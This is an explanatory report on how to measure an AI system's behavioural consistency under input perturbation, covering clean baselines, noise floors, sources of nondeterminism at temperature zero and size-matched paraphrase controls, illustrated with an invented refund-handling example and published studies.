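# Measuring how consistently an AI system behaves under perturbation: baselines, distances and the limits of a single coherence score

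## What a perturbation test of behaviour compares

A perturbation test changes something in an AI system's input or surroundings and checks whether the system's behaviour changes. The tester might reword a question, reorder the evidence, add an irrelevant remark, or remove a fact the answer depends on. Most systems tested this way are large language models, which learn from large amounts of text and generate replies to written prompts, or agents, which connect such a model to tools so that it can search, edit files or make payments.

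The method is older than these systems. When software engineers have no answer key, they use "metamorphic" tests, which check a relation between two outputs. For example, a search for red shoes in size 40 should never return more results than a search for red shoes. Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) applied the idea to language software in *Beyond Accuracy*. They tested commercial services that rate text as positive, negative or neutral, using tweets about airlines that they did not need to label. Swapping one place name for another should not change a tweet's rating, but it did in 20.8% of cases with Google's service at the time. When they added an insult such as "You are lame." to the end of a tweet, the same service rated the tweet noticeably more positive in 34.6% of cases.

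A second reason to perturb is that fixed tests become less informative once they are public. Developers can train on them, deliberately or not, and a good score then shows little beyond familiarity with the questions. *Machine Psychometrics* (2026) therefore treats perturbation as the main instrument of evaluation, used to measure how an agent's "response distribution changes when the same underlying task is reframed". The test compares distributions of responses rather than single answers. Paraphrases can leak into training data too, so perturbation solves the problem only while testers keep writing new ones.

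### One response is one draw

A language model generates text piece by piece, assigning probabilities to the possible next pieces at each step. The surrounding software picks one, usually with some randomness, so the same request can get different replies. The response distribution is how often each possible reply occurs when a tester runs the same item (one question, request or task) many times under one condition. A single reply is one draw from that distribution.

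This report uses one invented example, with invented counts, throughout. A shop uses a language model to handle refunds. Its policy allows refunds within 30 days, and a customer writes on day 33. The system can refuse, offer a partial refund, or refund in full, in increasing order of generosity. A tester runs the request twenty times in each of three conditions. In the clean condition, the model version, prompt, sampling settings, tools and history stay the same in every run. In the paraphrase condition, the tester rewords the customer's message without changing its meaning. In the loyalty condition, the customer adds that she has shopped there for many years, which the policy treats as irrelevant.

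| Condition (20 runs each) | Refuse | Partial refund | Full refund |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 14 | 4 | 2 |
| Paraphrase | 12 | 5 | 3 |
| Loyalty mentioned | 8 | 6 | 6 |

If one clean run and one perturbed run give different responses, a tester can hardly tell whether the perturbation caused the difference, because two clean runs often differ too. If the shares in the table are the true probabilities, two clean runs match (both refuse, both offer a partial refund or both pay in full) with probability 0.7² + 0.2² + 0.1² = 0.54, so they disagree 46% of the time. A clean run and a loyalty run match with probability 0.7 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.37, so they disagree 63% of the time.

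Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025) point out in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* that each output is a single realisation of a random variable, so the perturbation may not be the cause of a difference between two outputs. Their procedure samples many outputs from the original prompt and the same number from the perturbed prompt. It then compares the similarities among the original outputs with the similarities between original and perturbed outputs. If the perturbation has no effect, the two sets of similarities should look alike.

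More runs solve that problem but expose another. Acharyya, Priebe and Helm (2025), in *Testing for LLM response differences*, asked LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, "RA Fisher was a statistician. Was he great?" and then the same question with "R.A. Fisher". Over 168,700 runs of each version, the share of "Yes" answers was about 0.870 without the dots and 0.948 with them. A control test of the undotted question against itself showed no such gap. (The figure caption has the second question end "Was he a great man?", so the dots may not be the whole difference.) With only twenty runs of each, the expected "Yes" counts would be about 17 and 19, and nobody would notice the difference, but with enough runs a standard test rejects equality every time. Acharyya and colleagues call such a result statistically significant but not operationally significant, because the distribution has changed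 but no user would care. They suggest collecting wordings that the user regards as equivalent and testing whether a new prompt falls outside the range they cover.

### Three comparisons

The refund table allows three comparisons, and reports of "consistency" often run them together.

A tester can compare clean runs with other clean runs to measure the system's ordinary variability. The distance between two sets of clean runs is the noise floor. A tester can also compare clean runs with perturbed runs, such as counts of 14, 4 and 2 against 8, 6 and 6, or compare each response with a correct answer, which somebody has to decide. If a strict reading of the policy makes refusal correct, the system is right in 14 of 20 clean runs, 12 of the paraphrase runs and 8 of the loyalty runs.

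None of these three figures determines the other two. A system that paid in full on every run, whatever the customer wrote, would show no variability and no effect of perturbation, but on the strict reading it would be wrong every time. Novikova, Anderson and colleagues (2025) likewise note in their review, *Consistency in Language Models*, that a model may be internally consistent but factually wrong. They also found no agreed definition of consistency in the literature. Some studies sample many outputs from one input and others sample outputs across equivalent inputs, but both call what they measure consistency.

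How far the measurements can diverge in practice is clear from an audit of language-model judges, models whose job is to grade the output of other models. Hassell, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues (2026), in *MAWILE*, gave three judges three kinds of grading work: scoring conversations from 1 to 10 (the MT-Bench dataset), choosing the better of two answers to a search query (Search Arena), and marking solutions to school mathematics problems right or wrong (GSM8K). They ran each judge repeatedly on unaltered items, then on items with edits that preserved the meaning, and counted how often the verdict flipped by more than a permitted tolerance. For two of the judges, with the model Kimi K3 generating the edits, the figures in per cent were:

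| Task | Judge | Accuracy | Flips on repetition | Flips after harmless edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | Gemma 3 4B | 49.6 | 0.1 | 2.4 |
| MT-Bench | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 59.0 | 4.0 | 12.2 |
| Search Arena | Gemma 3 4B | 53.3 | 0.4 | 13.8 |
| Search Arena | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 66.1 | 2.6 | 8.1 |

On Search Arena, Gemma gives almost exactly the same verdicts when a test is repeated, but changes about one in seven after an edit that should make no difference. Its accuracy is little better than chance. A judge that always preferred the first answer would be an extreme case of this pattern, since its verdicts would never change on repetition but would change every time the answers were swapped. On MT-Bench, Gemma is the steadier of the two judges under harmless edits but the less accurate. Repeating the clean condition would not have revealed either of these facts.

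### Changes that should matter and changes that should not

Rewording a question should not change the answer, but removing a fact that the answer depends on should. Ribeiro and colleagues call a test of the first expectation an invariance test and a test of the second a directional expectation test. A test programme needs both, because a system that ignored its input entirely would pass every invariance test.

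Gemma's record on the mathematics task comes close to that. It marked about 91% of solutions correctly, and harmless edits flipped only 3.6% of its verdicts. But when Hassell and colleagues deliberately damaged items that Gemma had passed, only 9.2% of its verdicts moved in the right direction, compared with 67.6% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. These detection rates need some caution because they also depend on how well the items are damaged. When a different model generated the edits, DeepSeek's rate was 48.6%. Across the audit, changing the generator shifted detection rates by 7.5 percentage points on average, but shifted flip rates for harmless edits by only 0.5.

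*When Confidence Fails* (Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues, 2026) took 500 multiple-choice questions from Indian medical entrance examinations and replaced the correct option in each with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer". GPT-5, which had answered 82.8% of the original questions correctly, chose the new option in 19.2% of cases. GPT-4o, an older and slightly less accurate model, chose it in 38.2%. In the remaining cases, both models chose one of the wrong answers. The researchers also added warnings that the clinical details might be incomplete, and GPT-5's accuracy stayed between 82.0% and 83.6%, so a test that used only these warnings would make GPT-5 look stable.

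The removal test is flawed because it removes only the right option and leaves all the facts about the patient in the question. "Insufficient information" is therefore not strictly true, and a model that works out the answer has no accurate option to choose. Counting the chosen options also misses that GPT-5's average stated confidence fell from 0.81 on the original questions to 0.69 with the answer removed.

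Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Ask, Condition or Abstain*, avoid the flaw by removing a premise from the problem itself. Their missing-premise problems look like ordinary reasoning problems but lack a fact needed for a unique answer. They sort responses into five kinds: silently inventing the missing value, answering on a stated assumption, declining to answer, giving a formula with the unknown left as a variable, and asking for the missing fact. They rank asking highest and silent invention lowest. Anyone designing a directional test likewise has to specify in advance which changes count as right, because "the answer should change" is too vague to score.

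They also found that accuracy can rise while this kind of sensitivity falls. Reinforcement learning on complete problems only, with reward for correct final answers, raised Qwen3-8B's score on school mathematics from 83.7% to 93.9% but lowered its score on their scale for missing-premise behaviour from 22.8 to 8.7.

The same edit can be harmless under one task's rules but not under another's. In one audit that Hassell and colleagues describe, the planning software left changes of length out of the harmless set because the grading instructions named depth of response as a criterion. In the refund example, the shop's policy makes the loyalty remark irrelevant, so any change it causes counts against the system. At a shop whose policy lets staff reward long-standing customers, the same remark should move the system towards a refund, and the row 8, 6, 6 might be what the owner wants.

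### What "coherence" means

"Coherence" has at least three uses in this literature. In work on the quality of generated text, it means that the text reads well and hangs together. *When a Conceptor Complement Becomes Gain* (Razdan and Balamurugan, 2026) scores it with a rubric for intelligibility and connected ideas, explicitly apart from factual accuracy. Razdan and Balamurugan wrote that rubric after finding that an earlier one told the grader to ignore factual correctness but reserved the top mark for answers without hallucinations (invented facts). Under the corrected rubric, 872 of 960 responses received the top mark, so it could barely distinguish between responses. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) uses the term differently, defining incoherence as the share of a model's error that comes from variance rather than systematic bias.

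Coherence can also mean that a system behaves stably across conditions. Perrier and Bennett (2025), in *Agent Identity Evals*, treat this stability as part of what makes something a coherent agent. To measure it, they give an agent several equivalent prompts for each scenario, compare the outputs pair by pair, and compute the share of pairs whose distance falls below a threshold. The score depends heavily on the threshold, and a loose enough threshold gives every agent a score of 1.

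The refund system shows why these meanings need separating. All sixty of its replies could be faultlessly written and earn full marks for coherent text, even though a remark that should not count cut its refusals from 14 to 8. Here, a coherence score is a composite score, one number computed from several measurements, that expresses how consistently a system behaves under perturbation. Consistency means behaving the same way across repeated runs and across conditions that should not matter. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) uses the word more narrowly, for identical conditions only, and calls stability under perturbation "robustness".

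### The order of work

A tester starts with clean runs, in which nothing is perturbed, to estimate the system's response distribution. Without this behavioural baseline, the tester cannot say what a perturbation changed.

Next the tester chooses the perturbations and a control, which is a harmless change of similar size, such as the paraphrase in the refund example. Refusals fall from 14 to 12 when the wording changes and from 14 to 8 when the customer mentions her loyalty, so the effect to explain is the additional drop of four. Without a control, a finding may mostly reflect sensitivity to any edit. In *Compared to What?* (2026), a reanalysis of a dataset of altered medical prompts, only 5 of 120 tests remained significant when the comparison was with paraphrases that changed a similar amount of text. One perturbation is also seldom enough. Khanbayov, Sohail and colleagues (2026) show in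 *One Perturbation Is Not Enough* that identifying how the output depends on n inputs takes at least n independent perturbations, for systems whose response to a change does not depend on the test item.

The tester then chooses a distance, a number for how different two responses or two response distributions are. Even with three possible behaviours, the tester must decide whether a change from refusal to a full refund counts for more than a change from refusal to a partial one. The tester next checks whether the distance exceeds what chance would produce. With twenty runs per condition, a drop from 14 refusals to 12 could easily be luck, but a drop to 8 is harder to dismiss. The tester combines the distances from many items and many families of perturbation into one score only at the end, because averaging earlier would mix the system's ordinary variability with the effects the tester is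 looking for.

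## Recording the clean baseline

The refund system's clean counts (14 refusals, 4 partial refunds, 2 full refunds) describe it only under the conditions of those twenty runs, so the tester has to write down the set-up before counting anything. Without that record, if the supplier replaces the model next month or a colleague repeats the test with slightly different instructions, nobody can tell whether new counts reflect a perturbation or the changed set-up.

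### What to fix and what to log

*The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026), a tutorial that also uses a refund-handling support agent as its running example, separates five sources of variation in an AI agent: the random choice of text, the servers that run the model, the assembly of the model's input, the software that turns the model's text into actions, and the tools and data the agent acts on. Fixing the random seed (the number that starts the sequence of random choices) controls only the choice of text, so a database row can still change and a tool can still time out.

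The refund example has this problem if the system works out the age of an order from the current date. A tester who saves the customer's message and reruns it a week later is testing day 40 instead of day 33, and the system may be less generous on the later day. The tester therefore has to keep the date the same as well as the message.

| Component | What to record | In the refund example |
|---|---|---|
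| Model | Dated version, provider, date and time of each run | The version that answered, not just the product name |
| Prompt | The system prompt (the operator's standing instructions) and the user's message, in full | The policy text and the customer's exact words |
| Sampling settings | Every setting sent, and every setting left at its default | Temperature, reasoning effort, length limit |
| Tools and data | Tool list, tool descriptions, recorded outputs, clock | The order lookup returns the same order on the same date |
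| History | Earlier turns, stored memory, retrieved documents | A new conversation for every run |
| Scoring rule | Categories, treatment of non-answers, version of any grading model | What counts as a partial refund |

A baseline record needs the exact model version, because providers update models without changing the product name. *AlienBench* (Oppenlaender and Silvennoinen, 2026), a benchmark that asks models to describe imaginary creatures, lists the version identifier returned with the replies for each of its ten models, such as "claude-opus-5.5-20260921" for Claude Opus 5.5. The prompt needs to be recorded just as exactly, given the gap that Acharyya and colleagues found between "RA Fisher" and "R.A. Fisher".

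A model's earlier answer can change its next one. Lee and Park (2026), in *Measuring and Improving Behavioral Consistency in Large Language Models*, gave 26 models decision problems from student life, in Korean, and included each model's previous answer in its next input. Among the newer models, the rate of reversed decisions was 0.385 before the researchers applied their remedy. If a tester made all twenty refund runs in one conversation, the later runs would partly measure the system's reaction to its own first decision.

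The scoring rule is the easiest part for testers to leave out of the log, especially how it treats replies that fit no category. In *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling*, Shao, Tao and colleagues (2026) gave nine models seven questionnaires written for people, five times each in Chinese and in English. After a fixed number of retries, 13.3% of the items still had no valid answer. The rate ranged from 1.9% for Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite to 37.8% for DeepSeek-V3.2, so dropping these items would have removed far more of one model's behaviour than of another's. Shao and colleagues kept them as a separate category, although that category mixes refusals, replies that the question does not apply to an AI, and badly formatted output.

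The refund system needs such a category too. If 5 of 20 replies asked for the order number and 10 refused, the refusal share would be 50%, but a tester who discarded the five questions would report 67%.

### Why replies vary at temperature zero

The temperature setting controls how randomly a model chooses each token (a word or part of a word). At zero, the model always chooses the highest-scoring token, so identical requests should produce identical replies. Many testers therefore skip repeated runs.

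On ordinary servers, setting the temperature to zero does not guarantee identical replies. For *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), the AI company Thinking Machines sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to Qwen3-235B, a large open model, 1,000 times at temperature zero. It got 80 different replies, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 replies were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 began to give his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

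The same request can produce different replies because computers store numbers with a limited count of digits, which makes the result of a sum depend on the order of addition. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. A model's scores come from very long sums, which the graphics chip splits into parts, and how it splits them depends on how many requests it is processing together. A busy server groups more requests into one batch, so one customer's reply can change because of other customers' traffic. *LLM-42* (2026) traces how these small numerical differences pass through the model's layers and from one token to the next until they alter the text.

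Repeating the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times on one chip gives results that are identical to the last bit. Thinking Machines therefore rejects, for ordinary text generation, the popular explanation that outputs vary because parallel processors finish in an unpredictable order. The server is deterministic if its input includes everybody's requests, but a single user sees only one of them.

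Processing texts in batches instead of one at a time can change the top-scoring token, but only where two candidates almost tie. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, ran the same texts through a very small model (Qwen2.5-0.5B) one at a time, twice, and then in batches of 32. The top-scoring token never changed between the two solo passes. It changed at 62 of 32,640 steps between solo and batched processing, and all 62 were among the 4.3% of steps where the two leading scores were closest.

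Rare changes add up over a long reply, because every later token builds on the changed one. If 0.3% of tokens flipped independently, a 250-token reply would have about a 53% chance of containing at least one flip. In the same study, 53.8% of replies to school mathematics problems differed somewhere between solo and batched processing, before the researchers retrained the model to reduce the problem. Different texts can still show the same behaviour. A refund reply that opens with "Unfortunately" and one that opens with "I'm sorry" can both be refusals, so the tester counts decisions rather than matching strings.

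Testers who run a model on their own machines can remove most of this variation. With calculation routines that give the same result for any batch size, all 1,000 Feynman replies were identical, but the routines increased processing time from 26 to 42 seconds in a separate speed test on a smaller model. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty saw no flips with 32-bit numbers, which use roughly twice the memory and computation of the usual 16-bit formats.

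They also found that batching changed nothing for texts of 512 tokens at any batch size they tried. But for texts of 384 tokens, batches of 8 and 16 shifted the scores at more than half of the steps. A tester who used only the longer texts would have wrongly concluded that batching does not affect the scores.

Even if temperature zero were perfectly deterministic, it would not be a good baseline for a system that runs at a higher temperature. Suppose a single token decides the refund. When the customer mentions her loyalty, the probability of refusal falls from 0.7 to 0.4, the probability of a full refund rises from 0.1 to 0.3, and the probability of the remaining option rises from 0.2 to 0.3. Refusal is still the most likely outcome, so at temperature zero the system would refuse every time in both conditions. The test would show no effect, although in the deployed system customers who mention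 their loyalty would get full refunds three times as often. The numerical differences also persist at higher temperatures. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) treats them as shifts in the token probabilities, which can matter whenever the software samples from those probabilities.

### Models that expose no temperature setting

Some recent models do not let the tester set the temperature. In *GPT-5 models*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user whose example calls gpt-5-mini quotes the error returned for a request with temperature 0.2: the model accepts only the default value of 1. OpenRouter (2026), a service that passes requests on to many companies' models, states that for Claude Opus 4.7 it ignores temperature and the related settings top_p and top_k. A tester can therefore send temperature zero, receive a normal reply instead of an error, and log a setting that never took effect.

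Published work may already report a temperature that had no effect. Oppenlaender and Silvennoinen report a temperature of 1.0 for all ten models, including Claude Opus 5.5, which they accessed through OpenRouter. If the rule for Opus 4.7 also applies to Opus 5.5, the setting did not affect its replies.

For such models the baseline is the response distribution at the default settings, which the tester estimates from repeated runs. The log should state that the tester left temperature unset and record any remaining controls, such as reasoning effort (how much the model works through a problem before replying). Where the documentation is unclear, the tester can send the same request many times at two extreme temperatures. If the replies vary equally at both, the setting probably has no effect. Comparisons between models also need care, because a model at temperature zero will usually look steadier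 than one fixed at 1, and the difference may come entirely from the setting.

### Four baselines

Once the set-up is fixed, the tester has to decide what to compare perturbed behaviour with. Common choices are a single reply, repeated replies to one prompt, replies pooled over several wordings, and an answer from outside the system.

| Baseline | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
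| One reference response | That a reply differs from one earlier reply | Whether a second clean run would have differed too |
| Repeated runs of one prompt | How often each response occurs, and the noise floor for that wording | Whether the wording is typical |
| Repeated runs pooled over equivalent wordings | The range of behaviour that harmless rewording produces | Whether any of that behaviour is right |
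| An ideal or human answer | Whether the system is correct, or resembles people | How much the system varies |

Recording a single reference response takes only one run, and it works for software that always returns the same output. For the refund system, it can reverse the conclusion. If the reference is a refusal, which has a 70% chance, then 70% of further clean runs match it but only 40% of loyalty runs do, and the tester correctly concludes that the loyalty remark changed the system's behavior. If the reference is a full refund, only 10% of further clean runs match it, against 30% of loyalty runs, so the remark seems to make the system more consistent with its baseline.

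Repeated runs of one prompt remove that accident, but answers that agree across those runs may not hold when the prompt changes. The models that Shao and colleagues tested gave highly repeatable answers within one language, but their profiles shifted when the questionnaire changed from Chinese to English. Kimi-K2 left 6.5% of items without a valid answer in Chinese and 34.1% in English, a difference that five runs in Chinese alone would not have revealed.

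A human baseline requires choosing which people to test. Oppenlaender and Silvennoinen asked 100 paid online participants and ten models to describe a creature from another planet. Three judge models then counted how many of ten biological features, such as body symmetry or means of movement, differed from those of Earth animals. People averaged 1.93 differences, and the models' averages ranged from 2.16 to 6.88. The researchers caution against drawing strong conclusions from this gap, because a feature the writer never mentions scores zero and people paid to finish tasks quickly write less. Each person also wrote only once, so the human figures mix differences between people with variation within each person and cannot serve as a noise floor.

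### Working out the noise floor

Two clean runs of the refund system agree only 54% of the time. Sets of runs agree much better, but not perfectly, so the tester needs to know how far apart two clean sets usually are.

One simple distance between two sets is half the sum of the absolute differences between their shares. The shares in the clean and paraphrase rows differ by 0.10, 0.05 and 0.05, so the distance is 0.10. Those in the clean and loyalty rows differ by 0.30, 0.10 and 0.20, so the distance is 0.30.

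Now suppose the tester makes two separate sets of n clean runs and changes nothing between them. If a response has true probability p, the difference between its two observed shares has a standard deviation (typical spread) of √(2p(1−p)/n). The average size of such a difference, ignoring its sign, is about 0.8 times that. With n = 20 this comes to 0.116 for refusals, 0.101 for partial refunds and 0.076 for full refunds. Half their sum is about 0.15. In general:

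noise floor ≈ (1/√(πn)) × the sum of √(p(1−p)) over all responses

The paraphrase distance of 0.10 is below the noise floor of about 0.15, which is the average distance between two sets of twenty unperturbed runs. The paraphrase may still have an effect, but twenty runs are too few to detect one of this size. With 200 runs per set, the floor falls to about 0.05, and a true shift of 0.10 would begin to stand out. The loyalty distance of 0.30 is already twice the floor at twenty runs.

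The floor is inversely proportional to the square root of n, so halving it takes four times as many runs. To reach 0.02, the tester would need about 1,070 runs in each set for this item alone. The floor also depends on the item: it is zero for a request that the system always refuses and high for a borderline request, where refusing and paying are about equally likely. If the tester measures the floor on easy requests, ordinary variation on borderline requests will look like the effect of a perturbation.

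In practice nobody knows the true probabilities, so the tester has to estimate the floor, which is the distance that chance alone produces between two sets of clean runs. The tester can make forty clean runs, split them at random into two sets of twenty, compute the distance between the sets, and average the result over many random splits. The sets must be the same size as those in the real comparison, because smaller sets differ more by chance. If the tester takes the floor from 200 clean runs (0.05) and the paraphrase distance from twenty (0.10), the paraphrase appears to have an effect that the data do not support.

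### The clean prompt is one wording among many

All of this holds for a single wording of the customer's message. The tester could easily have written a different one, and calls this one "clean" only because it came first.

Oppenlaender and Silvennoinen measured how much the wording of a baseline prompt can matter. Their baseline was "Imagine a creature that lives on an alien planet. Describe it in detail." They wrote five rewordings by hand and ran each ten times per model, compared with thirty runs for the original. On a ten-point scale, Mistral Large 4 averaged 5.16 under the baseline wording and 5.27, 6.27, 7.40, 7.67 and 7.97 under the rewordings. It ranked second to Ministral 3 14B under the baseline wording and first under two of the rewordings. The models' scores typically differed by 1.21 points between any two wordings.

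Mistral Large 4's scores shifted the most, but averages over ten runs are noisy. Its scores under the baseline wording had a standard deviation of 2.20 from run to run. If scores under the rewordings varied as much, the difference between two averages would typically be off by about 0.8 through chance alone. Chance could therefore easily explain the gap between 5.16 and 5.27, but not plausibly the gap between 5.16 and 7.97.

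The same numbers show how a tester should spend a fixed budget of runs. The uncertainty of an average over several wordings has two parts:

variance of the average = (variance between wordings ÷ number of wordings) + (variance between runs ÷ total number of runs)

For Mistral Large 4, the variance between wordings is roughly 1.1, after subtracting the part due to the small number of runs, and the variance between runs is 4.8. Thirty runs of one wording give a standard error (the typical error of an average) of about 1.1 points. A thousand runs of one wording still give about 1.0, because repetition doesn't reduce the error from the choice of wording. Thirty runs spread over six wordings give about 0.6. These are rough estimates from six wordings, but they clearly support varying the wording over repeating it.

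For the refund system, pooling the clean and paraphrase runs gives 26 refusals, 9 partial refunds and 5 full refunds out of 40. The loyalty runs are 0.25 from this pooled baseline, compared with 0.30 from the clean wording alone. The correction is crude because it uses only one paraphrase. Ten wordings would give a better baseline, and the rewordings can later serve as matched controls for a perturbation of similar size.

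The choice of baseline wording also affects scores that divide by baseline accuracy. Rabanser and colleagues measure robustness to rewording by dividing accuracy on paraphrased prompts by accuracy on the original prompt and capping the result at 1. On the strict reading of the shop's policy, the refund system is right in 14 clean runs and 12 paraphrase runs, so it scores 12/14, or 0.86. If the tester had used the paraphrase as the clean prompt, the ratio would be 14/12, which the cap would reduce to 1.

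Pooling requires equivalent wordings, and whether they are equivalent is a matter of judgement. Oppenlaender and Silvennoinen avoided words such as "extraterrestrial" that might prompt strange answers, but one of their rewordings asks for an "organism" instead of a "creature". This change raised the scores of all ten models, by 2.4 points on average. An organism can be a plant or a microbe, which would differ from Earth animals anyway, so part of the rise may be a correct response to a different request. Pooling this wording with the others therefore includes a change of meaning in the baseline.

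### Baselines that go stale or miss real use

A baseline describes a system as it was on the day of the test. It can go out of date, most obviously when the model is updated, and the new version then needs its own baseline. Comparing the new version's perturbed runs with the old version's clean runs would mix the effects of the update with those of the perturbation.

Some changes come without a new version number. Until 22 June 2026, OpenRouter ignored one way of setting reasoning effort for Claude 4.6 and newer models, but since then it has passed the setting on. A tester who sent the same request before and after that date would have identical logs for two different conditions. Hosting matters as well. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) reports that one provider's copy of a model changed at nearly every check, while the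 copy run by the model's creator stayed stable.

Mixing clean and perturbed runs in random order over the same hours is the simplest way to make server load and unannounced updates affect both conditions alike. If all the clean runs happen on Monday and all the perturbed runs on Thursday, any change in between becomes part of the measured effect.

Controlled conditions can also differ from the conditions in which customers use the system. Hydari and Iqbal recommend snapshots and recorded tool outputs for replaying an agent's run. Recorded outputs keep the refund system's order lookup constant, but they include no result for a tool that the system did not call during the recording, so the replay fails when a change in behaviour leads to such a call. Short, well-spelled test messages sent one at a time to an idle server also differ from real customers' messages on a busy afternoon.

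A tester can keep two baselines. One uses frozen tools and a frozen clock, so the tester can attribute a change in behaviour to the perturbation. The other uses the deployed settings, live tools and wordings taken from real customer messages, so its noise floor is the variation the shop's customers would experience. If the loyalty remark moves decisions by 0.30 against the frozen baseline, but the live system already varies by that much from one day to the next, the daily variation is the shop's larger problem.

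## Choosing perturbations and matched controls

After recording the clean baseline, the tester can start changing the input. Suppose the refund customer's clean message reads "I bought these boots 33 days ago. Can I have a refund?" and the loyalty version adds "I have shopped with you for many years." The extra sentence mentions her loyalty, but it also makes the message 40 characters longer, gives it a friendlier tone and moves the question away from the end. Refusals fall from 14 to 8, and any of these changes could be responsible.

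### Every edit changes more than one thing

To tell a language model that a customer is loyal, a tester has to choose words, and the words have effects of their own. "I have shopped with you for many years", "loyal customer since 2015" and a line in the account record convey roughly the same fact, but the system may respond differently to each. In causal inference this is a compound treatment, an intervention that combines the factor of interest with whatever conveys it. There is therefore no single "effect of loyalty on refunds", because the effect depends on the wording.

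One remedy is to mention loyalty in ten different ways and check that the effect persists. *Compared to What?* instead measures how far a harmless rewording moves the system, then tests whether the edit of interest moves it further. The researchers took 919 diagnosis questions from MedQA, a set of medical examination questions, leaving out those where the patient's gender matters clinically. When they swapped every gendered term, an 8-billion-parameter model from the DeepSeek-R1 family changed its answer in 14.9% of cases. They then had GPT-5.2 paraphrase one sentence in each original question, changing as many tokens as the gender swap had. The DeepSeek model changed its answer in 14.1% of cases.

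The gap amounts to about seven questions out of 919, and chance alone would often produce one that large (p = 0.27). For a 70-billion-parameter model the rates were 7.4% and 6.0%, a gap that chance would produce less often (p = 0.04). Changing the patient's gender changes one in seven of the smaller model's diagnoses, but an equally small rewording changes about as many, which might worry a hospital more than a gender effect would. Without the paraphrases, a reader would attribute the changed diagnoses to gender.

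### Matching the size of the edit

A paraphrase is a fair control only if it changes about as much text as the edit of interest. In one experiment, researchers paraphrased 100 patient descriptions at five strengths and asked Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, yes-or-no questions about each patient's care. When the share of changed tokens rose from 5% to 60%, the flip rate rose from 6% to 14% for the question about managing at home and from 5% to 13% for the question about needing a clinic visit. A gender swap that changes 3% of the tokens would therefore look harmless next to a paraphrase that changes 40%.

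To build a matched control, they divided the number of tokens that the edit inserted, deleted or replaced by the length of the original. GPT-5.2 then paraphrased the original, was told what share of tokens its paraphrase had changed, and tried again, up to 50 times, until that share was within half a percentage point of the edit's. If no attempt came that close, they kept the closest one that did not exceed the edit's share. In a 58-token message about arm pain after sneezing, the gender swap changed one token, and the control replaced "somewhat" with "fairly".

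This worked for small edits, where 153 of the 157 controls for edits of up to 5% hit their targets. It worked badly for rewrites in colourful or hesitant language, which typically changed more than half of the tokens. Only 43 of the 196 controls for edits above 20% hit their targets, and all the others changed too little text. For example, the colourful version of the sneezing message took 222 token changes, but its best control had only 142.

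The researchers used these controls to reanalyse MedPerturb, a dataset whose creators had concluded that gender and writing style influence language models more than they influence clinicians. They ran 120 tests across four kinds of edit, three questions, five measures of change and two models. Only five results were significant, and all of them came from colourful language on the smaller model, where the flip rate on the home-care question was 17 percentage points higher than the control's. The undersized controls may have inflated that gap somewhat, although half of the controls for colourful language reached at least 97% of their target size.

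The results for style depended on the control. As a second control, the researchers put a fixed sentence, "A family member came with me to the appointment.", in front of the original text. Compared with this control, colourful and hesitant language had significant effects on both models. But adding one sentence changes far less text than a full rewrite, so the size of the edit probably explains much of the difference. The gender edits had no significant effect compared with either control.

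### Why the noise floor is not enough

Checking that the shift exceeds the noise floor does not replace paraphrase controls, because rewording alone can also cause a shift. *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops* (2026), which studies models whose output becomes their next input, corrects only for noise. It runs two unperturbed copies beside each perturbed run, and subtracts the rate at which the copies end differently from the rate at which the perturbed run differs from one of them. In the refund example, the same subtraction leaves 17 points, because a loyalty run differs from a clean run 63% of the time and two clean runs differ 46% of the time. But a paraphrase run differs from a clean run about 51% of the time, so rewording alone accounts for roughly 5 of those 17 points.

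For each of MedPerturb's 24 combinations of edit, question and model, the researchers sampled ten answers to the original prompt and ten to the edited one, and tested whether the two sets differed by more than repeated sampling would explain. Fourteen combinations did, but twelve of these showed no significant effect when compared with matched paraphrases. The two tests use different data, however. The noise test uses ten sampled answers per prompt, whereas the paraphrase test uses the model's probabilities for two of its five measures and a majority vote over three answers for the other three. The paraphrase test is also harder to pass, and the researchers do not estimate how much of the drop from fourteen to two comes from the change of baseline.

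### Testing the test

A procedure that dismisses most effects may be unable to detect any. The researchers therefore added a positive control, an edit that should have a large effect. They swapped the patient's gender and asked "Is this patient male?" The 8B model changed its answer in 87% of cases and the 70B model in 96%, 84 and 96 points above the paraphrase rates. For a negative control, they raised the patient's age by one year and asked the same question. On the 8B model, four of the five measures showed no significant effect, and the fifth was just below the conventional significance threshold (p = 0.046).

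The refund tester can do the same. Changing "33 days" to "23 days" brings the order inside the refund period, so the system should almost never refuse. If it still often does, something is wrong with the system or the test, and a small loyalty effect would be weak evidence. Replacing "boots" with "shoes" should not affect the decision.

The age edit shows that a tiny change rarely triggers a false alarm, and the gender question shows that the test can detect a very large effect. Neither control shows whether the test would detect a moderate effect with 100 patient descriptions.

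### What a null result can mean

The researchers warn that no rewording of a clinical description is guaranteed to preserve its meaning. A paraphrase that shifts the emphasis may flip an answer for a good reason. Such flips raise the baseline that the edit of interest has to exceed, which makes the test conservative. The researchers therefore read a null result as a failure to distinguish the edit from rewording, not as proof that the edit has no effect.

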